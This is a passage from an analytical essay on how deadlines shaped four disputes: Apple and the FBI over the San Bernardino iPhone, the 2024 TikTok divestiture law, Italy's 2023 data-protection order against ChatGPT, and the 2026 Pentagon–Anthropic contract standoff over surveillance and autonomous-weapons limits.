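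In its application, the government credited worldwide publicity with bringing in offers of help. Publicity did bring in many offers, but a prosecutor told Pym that each of the earlier ones had failed. The Justice Department's inspector general found in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) that the method that worked came from a company the FBI already knew.

Two units of the FBI's technology division broke into phones. One mainly handled criminal cases and led the work on Farook's phone. The other mostly served national security investigations and used classified tools. Its chief told the inspector general that nobody had asked him for help, and that he had long understood there was a "line in the sand" against using such tools in criminal cases. After hearing at a managers' meeting on 11 February that the first unit was stuck and preparing to go to court, he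 began calling contractors. One had completed almost 90 percent of a method for that model of phone but had set the work aside. It prioritized the work at his request, delivered a solution on 16 March, and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March.

The inspector general found that neither Comey nor the prosecutors had made false statements, because the FBI could not open the phone at the time. But the first unit had not checked with the bureau's trusted contractors before its chief advised that only Apple could help. A senior engineer had made the inquiries informally and kept no record of whom he asked. When the contractor succeeded, the case against Apple could no longer go forward. This annoyed the unit's chief, who asked his colleague why he had brought the contractor in.

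The digital rights group EFF (2018) said this supported its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about the phone. The evidence supports that suspicion more strongly for the unit chief than for the bureau as a whole. Amy Hess, the senior official who prompted the inquiry, had suspected him of staying silent to get a ruling, but investigators found no sign that anyone had hidden a working method. The FBI's leaders seem to have gone to court on an untested assumption. The FBI said the contractor had developed the method on its own initiative, but the inspector general favored the differing account of the official who dealt with the contractor, which two colleagues' testimony supported.

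The FBI went 70 days without asking the contractor, and the official who finally asked did so when he heard that a court filing was close. More time alone had not prompted the search. If the first unit had asked in December, the FBI might have had its data before anyone drafted an order against Apple.

### Did delay help Apple?

On 29 March, the *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) canceled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. In New York, the government had asked a higher-ranking judge to overrule Orenstein, but in April somebody supplied the passcode and she dismissed that request as moot too. No appeals court considered either case.

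Congress did not answer the question either. In April 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft law that would have required companies to hand over readable data, or help the government get it, whenever a court ordered them to. Technology companies and cryptographers attacked it, the White House did not back it publicly, and the senators never formally introduced it. The proposal stalled despite the San Bernardino attack and its sponsors' seniority, perhaps because the FBI had announced two weeks earlier that it had unlocked the phone, so supporters could no longer cite it as a reason to act.

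| Fact | Apple and the FBI |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack of 2 December 2015; the government's court application of 16 February 2016 |
| Clock-setter | Prosecutors, who drafted the five-day deadline; then the judge, who extended it |
| Days available | Five business days to object, extended to 35 days before a hearing; the government withdrew after 41 |
| Objections heard before or after the act | After the order, but before anyone could enforce it |
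| Who had gained when the window closed | The FBI got the data; Apple avoided writing the software |
| What survived later review | No ruling on the law in California; an unreviewed refusal in New York |

The delay made the demand unnecessary, which benefited Apple. If Pym had heard only the government and Apple, and had enforced her order at the start of March, Apple would probably have appealed. If it had obeyed instead, it would have spent several weeks writing the software and finished at about the same time as the contractor that unlocked the phone. The FBI would have got into the phone no sooner, and prosecutors elsewhere would have had a precedent to cite and a program to request.

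Apple's money and lawyers mattered because it could contest the order in court. A judge could move its deadline, unlike the one Anthropic faced in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. A small company served with the same order might have complied within the five days, as Apple had with earlier requests.

But the delay did not give Apple the legal protection it wanted or make its customers safer. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details of the contractor's method and so could not share them with Apple, which did not know how to fix the flaw. The government had also lost some credibility. DNA India's *FBI sought iPhone order before exhausting options, says US inspector general* suggested that the inspector general's 2018 findings could make it harder to force companies to help in future. In January 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, publicly pressed Apple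 to help unlock two iPhones that had belonged to the gunman who attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Four months later the FBI got into them without Apple's help.

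## The TikTok law of 2024

Judge Pym could extend Apple's deadline after one telephone conference because she had set it in her own order. In 2024 Congress set a deadline by statute, which should have made it much harder to move. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell the app's American business or lose its American users. The House of Representatives passed the first version eight days after it was introduced. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but two presidents in a row declined to enforce it. ByteDance kept the business for another year and still owns almost a fifth of it.

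### Four years of failed attempts

President Trump had tried to act alone in August 2020. He used a law that lets presidents restrict foreign commerce in a declared emergency to order a ban on dealings with ByteDance, starting in 45 days. Two federal courts blocked the ban before it took effect, because that law does not let a president stop the flow of information across borders. In a second order, Trump told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and the Biden administration agreed to pause the case and negotiate.

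The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the appeals court ruling on the Act, describes those talks. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls in 2021 and 2022. The company offered to run its American operations through a separate subsidiary whose top managers would need government approval. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect the code, and officials could shut the app down in some circumstances. The government rejected the offer because some data would still go to China, ByteDance would keep some control, and officials did not trust the company or have enough staff to monitor it.

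The emergency order had failed within weeks and the negotiation after about two years, but officials learned from them what they wanted and where the law was weak. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the House that the intelligence agencies had asked Congress for more authority. Dan Bishop, a Republican opponent, complained that Justice Department lawyers had helped design the bill to survive lawsuits. So although the text was new, the proposal was largely ready-made.

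Members had also heard the argument before. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), lists classified briefings from March 2023 onward, including one in June 2023 that was open to all House members. The last took place on 29 February 2024, five days before the bill was introduced. Lawmakers heard the warnings, mostly in private, until enough of them were persuaded to pass the bill quickly without an accident or attack to prompt them.

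### Eight days in the House

Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. Two days later the House Energy and Commerce Committee held its only hearing on the text. House rules normally require a week's notice, but Pallone and the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, waived it on national security grounds. The public part of the hearing, *Legislation to Protect American Data and National Security from Foreign Adversaries* (2024), lasted from 10:05 to 10:21 a.m. Members then voted 43 to 0 to hear the witnesses in secret. Pallone, who had asked for the hearing, said he was disappointed in "how rushed this process has been" and that the bill raised complex constitutional questions. That afternoon the committee approved the bill 50 to 0, without amendment.

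On 13 March the House passed the bill by 352 to 65. The leadership used a procedure called suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, allows no amendments from the floor and limits debate to 40 minutes.

Members had time to read the bill, which one supporter said was 12 pages long. They could also look through the public record, much of which was journalism, including reports that ByteDance employees had used the app's data to track American reporters. The committee's report shows signs of hurry. It had no cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, and one footnote still contains a drafter's reminder to find a better citation.

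Members couldn't test the secret evidence against TikTok's answers. TikTok's chief executive had testified a year earlier, before there was a bill to discuss, and the witnesses on 7 March came from the government. TikTok later said in its *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) that the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on the app or taken their data. The government's case was about what China could do under its laws, which compel companies to help its intelligence services. That is a reasonable basis for a law, but members had to judge the risk after a hearing with only one side present.

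House members left open the most important question, who would buy TikTok, although examining it required no secret evidence. The Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) shows that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, asked this in the debate and Sheila Jackson Lee, a Democrat, asked it in a written statement. Supporters mostly assumed that someone would. Krishnamoorthi cited the dating app Grindr, whose Chinese owner had sold it "quickly" after American officials objected. But the committee's report dates the Grindr agreement to May 2019 and cites a news story about the sale from March 2020, about ten months later. Grindr was a far smaller company than TikTok, and this bill allowed only six months. China had also restricted the export of recommendation algorithms in 2020, so ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to sell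 the part of TikTok that buyers wanted most. By January 2025 the U.S. government no longer disputed that a sale within the final, longer deadline was commercially infeasible.

On the morning of the committee vote, TikTok sent many users a notice urging them to call Congress, and their calls flooded members' offices. Supporters of the bill took this as proof of their case, because a Chinese-owned app had just mobilized Americans, some of them children, to lobby on its behalf. With more time, campaigners might have organized the same opposition without the company's help.

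### Must-pass bills

The Senate did not hurry. After a classified briefing on 20 March, Mark Warner, the chair of its intelligence committee, called it "very powerful" and wanted to declassify some of it for the public, according to The Hill's *Senate Intelligence Chair aims to declassify aspects of ‘powerful’ TikTok briefing* (2024). Michigan Public's *Senators push to declassify TikTok intel and hold a public hearing* (2024) reported that senators of both parties shared that aim. The Senate never held the proposed public hearing. In April the House speaker, Mike Johnson, put the bill into a $95 billion package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and other allies, which President Biden badly wanted. The House approved the part containing the TikTok provisions by 360 to 58 on 20 April. The Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18 on 23 April, and Biden signed it the next day. The deliberation window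 lasted 50 days, but the final text had been public for only a week when Biden signed it.

Lawmakers call a measure like the aid package a must-pass bill because too many of them need it for it to fail. Provisions attached to such a bill are rushed along with it even if they aren't urgent themselves. Ukraine was short of ammunition, but nothing about TikTok would have changed if senators had taken until June. Because there was one vote on everything, a senator who disliked the TikTok provisions but wanted to arm Ukraine could not vote against those provisions alone, so a vote for the package did not necessarily mean support for them. The Christmas tree laws that Laer described work the same way.

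Congress had passed technology laws this way before. It included the 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices in a year-end spending law. It also used a spending law to pass the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American police demand data that companies store abroad. No committee had voted on the CLOUD Act.

Adding a provision to such a bill takes the consent of the leaders who assemble the package, and usually of anyone whose opposition could sink it. Johnson had reason to add the TikTok text, since it might attract votes for the aid. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee where the bill had stalled, wanted a concession in return for her support. West Hawaii Today's *Legislation that could force a TikTok ban revived* reported that she pushed for more time for a sale. The new text allowed 270 days instead of 180, and the president could add up to 90 more if he certified real progress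 toward a deal.

The longer divestiture period was the one substantial change of the spring, and it had an effect that few people seem to have planned. The original period would have run out on 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election. The longer one ended on 19 January 2025, the day before the next president took office. Trump had said publicly, during the eight days the House spent on the bill, that he now opposed a ban because it would help Facebook. The bill's critics in the House worried that it gave presidents too much power to ban apps, but none of them asked on the floor what would happen if a president refused to use that power.

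### The courts and the secret evidence

The Act required any challenge to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. TikTok sued in May, and the court heard the case on 16 September and upheld the law on 6 December. On 16 December, TikTok asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The justices took the case two days later, heard it on 10 January and ruled on 17 January. Trump, then president-elect, had asked them to delay the deadline, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* notes that the ruling did not mention his request.

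In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the Act was constitutional. The appeals court had assumed that the strictest test for limits on speech applied, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. The Supreme Court used a more lenient test for laws that don't target what people say. It held that protecting the data of 170 million Americans was an important aim unrelated to speech, and that forcing a sale did not burden much more speech than that aim required.

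The justices acknowledged the time pressure in their opinions. In an unsigned opinion, the majority urged caution because of the "expedited time allowed for our consideration" and said its analysis was narrow. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, complained that the Court had had "a fortnight" to decide the case and called his own views tentative. The justices could have suspended the law while they considered it, but they kept to a date that had come out of Cantwell's bargaining.

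The government gave the appeals court classified filings that TikTok could not see. In September 2024 it added the transcript of the closed House hearing, along with a redacted version for the public (Justice Department, *Notice of Filing Classified Transcript Ex Parte and Filing Amended Redacted Transcript*, 2024). TikTok asked the judges to reject the secret filings or to appoint a special master, an outside expert who could limit the unfairness. The appeals judges accepted the filings, but both they and the Supreme Court based their decisions on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional problems.

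Still, some of the secret evidence influenced the rulings indirectly. Congress had formed its judgment about the threat partly in closed briefings, and both courts deferred to that judgment without having to decide whether the experts who gave the briefings were right. One member, Larry Bucshon, told the House that hearing from national security experts the week before had made the danger clear.

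The courts also gave a lot of weight to the years before the bill. The D.C. Circuit said the long effort by both branches to investigate TikTok and consider its proposals weighed heavily in the law's favor. In effect, the executive branch's slow negotiation with TikTok made up for the quick deliberation in Congress. This seems partly fair, since officials had examined the alternatives carefully. But TikTok had made its case to the officials who wanted the new power, and legislators are supposed to be a separate check on them.

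The Supreme Court's use of the legislative record is easier to question. TikTok argued that Congress had acted mainly because it feared Chinese propaganda, a motive that might require the tougher test. The justices answered that Congress would have passed the same law over data collection alone, citing the committee report and the "striking bipartisan support" in both chambers. But the Senate's 79 votes were for a package that also included military aid to Ukraine. In the House, Nancy Pelosi spent most of her speech on Chinese censorship and propaganda, and several other supporters focused on manipulation. Forty minutes of debate is weak evidence that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

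### The president and the deadline

Biden's administration said it would leave enforcement to Trump. TikTok shut itself down in the United States late on 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to protect the companies that kept it running. The Act fines app stores and hosting firms, not TikTok, up to $5,000 for each user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users.

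On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. Orders in April, in June and on 16 September extended the pause to 16 December, and a fifth order, on 25 September, extended it to 23 January 2026. None of these orders used the one extension the Act allowed, which required the president to certify to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. No such agreements existed in January 2025.

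In his first order, Trump relied on his constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign policy, and complained that a deadline one day before his inauguration had left him no time to study the matter. Attorney General Pam Bondi went further in letters to Apple, Google and other companies, which became public in July 2025. She wrote that the Act did not override the president's core national security powers, that the companies had not broken the law by serving TikTok, and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them.

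Presidents often decline to enforce a law against particular people, and courts rarely interfere. Critics such as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said this case was different, because a president may choose not to sue but can't make illegal conduct legal, and a promise from one attorney general may not bind the next. Others compared the letters to the power that English kings once claimed to excuse their subjects from Acts of Parliament. The text of the Act supports the critics, since it says the attorney general "shall" pursue violations. The defense that Trump needed time to arrange the sale Congress wanted is plausible for the first 75 days but much less so for a whole year. But only someone with the right to sue could challenge the orders in court, and no court had ruled on them when the sale closed. Congress, which had passed the law in only 50 days, did nothing to enforce it.

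### Terms of the sale

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (a private equity firm) and MGX (an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi) each took 15 percent of a new joint venture that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as under foreign control. Most of the rest went to affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors. Americans hold a majority of the board. Oracle stores the data, and the venture retrains ByteDance's recommendation algorithm on American users' data under a license. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

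The Act requires a sale to rule out any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation over the algorithm. A license from ByteDance is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the Act lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had declared in September that the plan did.

The result looks a lot like the offer that officials rejected in 2022. In both, Oracle guards the data and checks the code. The new owners and board make a difference because ByteDance can no longer simply give orders. It is much less clear whether the government can now detect a hidden change in the software, one of its main concerns in 2022.

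| Fact | The TikTok law |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No new harm; the bill's introduction on 5 March 2024, after a classified briefing |
| Clock-setter | Congress, using the urgency of foreign aid; after January 2025, the president |
| Days available | Eight in the House and 50 to signature; then 270 to sell, and in practice 638 |
| Objections heard before or after the act | Briefly before, mostly without TikTok; in full afterwards, in two courts |
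| Who had gained when the window closed | The executive, which got the authority it lacked in 2020; the lawmakers who wanted ByteDance out |
| What survived later review | The whole Act, in court; its deadline did not survive the president |

### Who gained

The law gave the executive a power in April 2024 that courts had denied it four years earlier. It was just as useful to a later president who disliked it, because ByteDance could keep its American business only on terms he approved. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, had warned the House that some future president might use the bill "to profit and silence". She was thinking of bans, but a president has more bargaining power if he can threaten a ban and suspend it at will.

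The outcome was a partial win for the lawmakers who wanted to limit Chinese control. They got a change of ownership that two years of negotiation had failed to produce, but it came a year late and left the algorithm licensed from ByteDance. They might have benefited most from more time in March 2024, since Congress could have considered how to make an unwilling president enforce the law, perhaps by letting private parties sue.

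Thomas Massie, a Republican opponent of the law, predicted that the main winner would be Facebook. That would probably have been true of a ban, but TikTok was offline for less than a day and missing from the American app stores for under four weeks, so its rivals never got the users they might have expected. Oracle, which already hosted TikTok, did better, keeping the hosting contract and gaining a share of the company. Vice President JD Vance had valued the American business at about $14 billion, far below many analysts' estimates, which suggests that the buyers got a bargain. They got it more because of their standing with the White House than because of anything in the law.

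Massie had also asked for a sunset clause, but the House passed the bill without one. Any president can still use the Act to designate other apps from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and need only give public notice and send Congress a report 30 days beforehand.

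## Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023 Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data for ChatGPT. He acted without waiting for his three colleagues. The Garante already had the power to issue such an order, whereas the American government took four years and needed a new statute to force the sale of TikTok. Parliament elects the Garante's members, and they don't answer to ministers, so the order didn't need the consent of Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister who called it disproportionate.

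### A small leak and four larger complaints

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI, the bug also exposed the names and email addresses of some paying subscribers, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. It affected 1.2 percent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day, reported it to the Irish data protection regulator on 23 March, and told the affected users the next day. It didn't notify the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press.

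The leak prompted the order, but the Garante's main complaints were that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, that it had no legal ground for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. If valid, these complaints had applied since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When the Garante eventually fined OpenAI, it rated the failure to report the leak as a minor violation and the failures over information, legal grounds and age checks as serious.

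In Kingdon's terms, the leak opened a policy window to act on older concerns. The Garante also had a remedy ready, because eight weeks earlier it had issued the same kind of order against Replika, a companion chatbot, largely to protect children.

### The power behind the order

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets each national authority limit a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently, or ban it. Processing covers almost anything a company can do with data, including collecting and storing it. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no recognized EU base in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it in that authority's country. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before Italy's order,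 but the Irish regulator did not recognize it as the company's EU base until 15 February 2024.

Italian rules let the Garante's president act alone when a matter is too urgent for the board to meet in time. The measure lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), objected that the order gave no reasons for the urgency. His objection was reasonable, since the bug was ten days old and already fixed, and the board managed to meet OpenAI's executives by video six days after the order. The better argument for urgency was that the processing was still going on and 1.8 million Italians used the service that month. That was a reason to act soon, but a few more days would probably have made little difference.

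The order took effect immediately. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply and to answer the complaints. If it ignored the order, OpenAI could have been fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

### Twenty-nine days offline

OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, pointed out that the Garante had limited data processing and had not itself blocked the service. The distinction made little practical difference, because ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type. But blocking Italian users did nothing about the Italian data OpenAI had already used for training, the subject of the Garante's most difficult complaint.

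OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, met the Garante's board on the 5th, and offered to cooperate in letters on the 6th and 7th. The board still confirmed the order on the 8th. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the order if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April, and the other two had later deadlines. OpenAI later said that it had sent the Garante a letter of commitments before the conditions were set, so it had a part in shaping them. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day.

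| What the Garante asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A notice telling everyone, including people who don't use ChatGPT, how it trains models on personal data | Published one |
| A way for people who aren't users to object to training on their data | Added an online form for people in Europe |
| A way to correct false information about a person, or to delete the data if correction is impossible | Took requests by form or email, but said it was still researching correction |
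| A link to the privacy notice that people can read before signing up | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages |
| A different legal ground for training on users' data: consent or "legitimate interest", not contract | Chose legitimate interest, which doesn't require users' permission |
| An easy way for users to keep their conversations out of training | Provided a form, as it had since February 2023 |
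| An age gate when users first returned | Asked new users for a birth date and existing users to confirm their age |
| A plan for proper age checks by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Sent options on 31 May, and on 29 September chose an outside company, Yoti, to check them |
| A publicity campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Ran a newspaper interview, newspaper advertisements and a web page without the Garante's agreement |

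Some of these changes had begun before the order. OpenAI had started documenting its legal ground for training in January 2023, and users could already opt out. The clearest gains were for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that these people had no way to object to training on their data until the Garante stepped in. The age gate was also new, but a child could pass it by typing a false birth date.

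Yoti's checks were more demanding. Users could scan an identity document or take a selfie, from which software estimated their age with an average error of 1.79 years. OpenAI planned to use these checks only in Italy.

The Garante wanted the campaign to reach the whole public, because almost anyone in Italy with information about them online might be in the training data. The regulator complained that OpenAI had not consulted it, and judged the company's later proposals for radio and television inadequate. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time.

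### What the Garante left undecided

The Garante accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal ground, but never ruled on whether it could justify training on personal data collected from the web. A company that relies on this ground doesn't need consent, but its interest has to outweigh the rights of the people concerned. In its 2024 decision, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal ground before launching ChatGPT. It sent the question of legitimate interest to the Irish regulator, along with its complaint about false information.

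Other European authorities did not settle these questions either. On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Its May 2024 report gave preliminary views, including that warning users about errors does not excuse a company from the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the board adopted an opinion on how privacy law applies to AI models. It was the first such guidance for the whole of Europe, but it did not decide the case against OpenAI.

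### The fine that did not last

The Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges in January 2024, almost ten months after the emergency order. On 2 November it fined the company €15 million for five violations and ordered a new six-month publicity campaign. The changes OpenAI had made in 2023 counted in its favor. A Rome judge suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount.

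On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision. Its only ground was that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that Italy should have sent the whole file to the Irish regulator once that regulator had recognized OpenAI's base in Dublin. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by February 2024, and had sent Ireland only those that were continuing. The court replied that, under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, what mattered was who had authority when a final decision was made. It added that other national regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

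*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, argues that this leaves a gap, because the Irish regulator probably cannot punish OpenAI for what it did before it had a base in Ireland, in which case nobody can. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it expects the Irish regulator to take up the complaints.

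The Garante lost its fine because it acted too slowly. A final decision within the 322 days between the emergency order and Ireland's recognition of OpenAI's base would have avoided the problem that led the court to annul the fine. A careful investigation of a new technology may well take longer than that. But the emergency order produced its results within a month, while OpenAI still had no other European regulator to turn to.

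### DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, the Garante again used its power to limit data processing, this time against the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek. Garante Privacy (2026), its review of the previous year, notes that people had downloaded the app millions of times in a few days. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

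There was therefore little to negotiate. OpenAI had wanted to return to Italy and offered changes within a week, and its case ended with new protections. DeepSeek's owners did neither, and the ban imposed under the same power was still in place in March 2026. That ban might reduce the amount of data the companies collect in Italy, but it has not given Italians who already used the app a notice or a way to object.

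According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek. If the company opened a recognized base in the EU before they finished, the Rome court's reasoning would rule out any fines they were still preparing. Emergency measures are safer because the court named urgent action to protect people's rights as an exception to the one-stop shop, but the GDPR limits them to three months when another country's authority is in charge. The Garante could still act quickly against a company with an Irish base, but it would have less time to bargain.

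### Quick protections or a symbol?

There is a fairly strong case that the order was symbolic. OpenAI kept the data it had collected and the models trained on it, and no regulator ruled on whether the training was lawful. The fine no longer stands. The Garante's order applied to one company in one country, more than three years before a US order took AI models offline. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the result "One Fine, Zero Survivors" in its title.

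The same article also makes the best case for the order. Within weeks, Italy's regulator had obtained a clearer notice, a way to refuse training and an age gate in a product with a huge number of users. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in the spring of 2023, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The comparison is useful but may make Italy look better than it should, because other regulators had less reason to hurry once OpenAI had extended some of its changes to the rest of Europe, and their cases passed to Ireland in 2024.

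Regulators can sometimes get companies to change their practices without a ban. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta, without a formal penalty, to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with better notices and ways to object. In August 2024 the same regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its chatbot on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases the regulator had authority over a company that wanted to keep operating in Europe. Italy had the same advantage over OpenAI and might have won similar changes by threatening an order and giving the company a few weeks to reply.

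| Fact | Italy's order against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The data leak of 20 March 2023 |
| Clock-setter | The Garante, which chose when to act and set the deadlines for changes |
| Days available | Ten from the leak to the order; then 20 to reply, and 29 until ChatGPT returned |
| Objections heard before or after the act | After the president's order, but before the board confirmed it |
| Who had gained when the window closed | Safety advocates, since the regulator had halted the processing; notices, objection forms and an age gate followed within a month |
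| What survived later review | The product changes and the power to act urgently; the fine did not |

The order led to real but modest protections, and the timetable helps explain why they were modest. OpenAI had 17 days between receiving the conditions and reporting that it had met the first seven. That was enough time to write a notice, build a form and ask for a birth date, but not to remove people's data from a trained model or settle whether collecting it had been lawful. The Garante required neither before it let ChatGPT return. The regulator had less leverage once the service was back, and OpenAI failed to meet one of the two conditions with later deadlines, the publicity campaign.

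## The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic had bargained for months, and had narrowed their disagreement to two uses of Anthropic's model, Claude, when the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In Italy, the regulator had stopped ChatGPT before bargaining with its developer, which wanted to return.

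American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed, the terms let military users do more with Claude than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations. The terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. The limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

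### Months of talks, then three days

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new department-wide platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

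The word "lawful" caused serious disagreement even though the law already binds the Pentagon. Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law had not caught up. An agency might lawfully collect many scattered facts about people and have a model assemble them into something no legislator had considered. He also said Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Each side had a reasonable point, and a buyer and seller who disagree about terms normally part ways. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

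Two events in January made a deal harder. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that the company might interfere with future missions. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. His ultimatum the next month used this language, which was by then more than six weeks old.

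Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The second threat treated Claude as essential to national defense, which was hard to reconcile with barring it as too dangerous to use.

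Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every agency on social media to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. "This decision is final," he wrote. Some agencies cut off access to Claude that day, and State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

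The deliberation window lasted three days from the ultimatum to the president's order, or seven to the formal designation on 3 March. Hegseth, a party to the dispute, set the deadline. If nobody had acted on 27 February, the armed forces would have gone on using Claude under the terms they had accepted for two years. Trump and Hegseth still allowed the Pentagon to keep using it for up to six more months. In its 2016 dispute with the FBI, Apple could ask a judge for more time before anyone enforced the order against it, but Anthropic could ask only Hegseth, and it could not sue until he had acted.

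Hours after the Pentagon announced the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it allowed all lawful purposes and tied those limits largely to existing law and policy, which Anthropic thought inadequate. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but he identified the real difference between the two companies' terms.

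### Reasons that came after the decision

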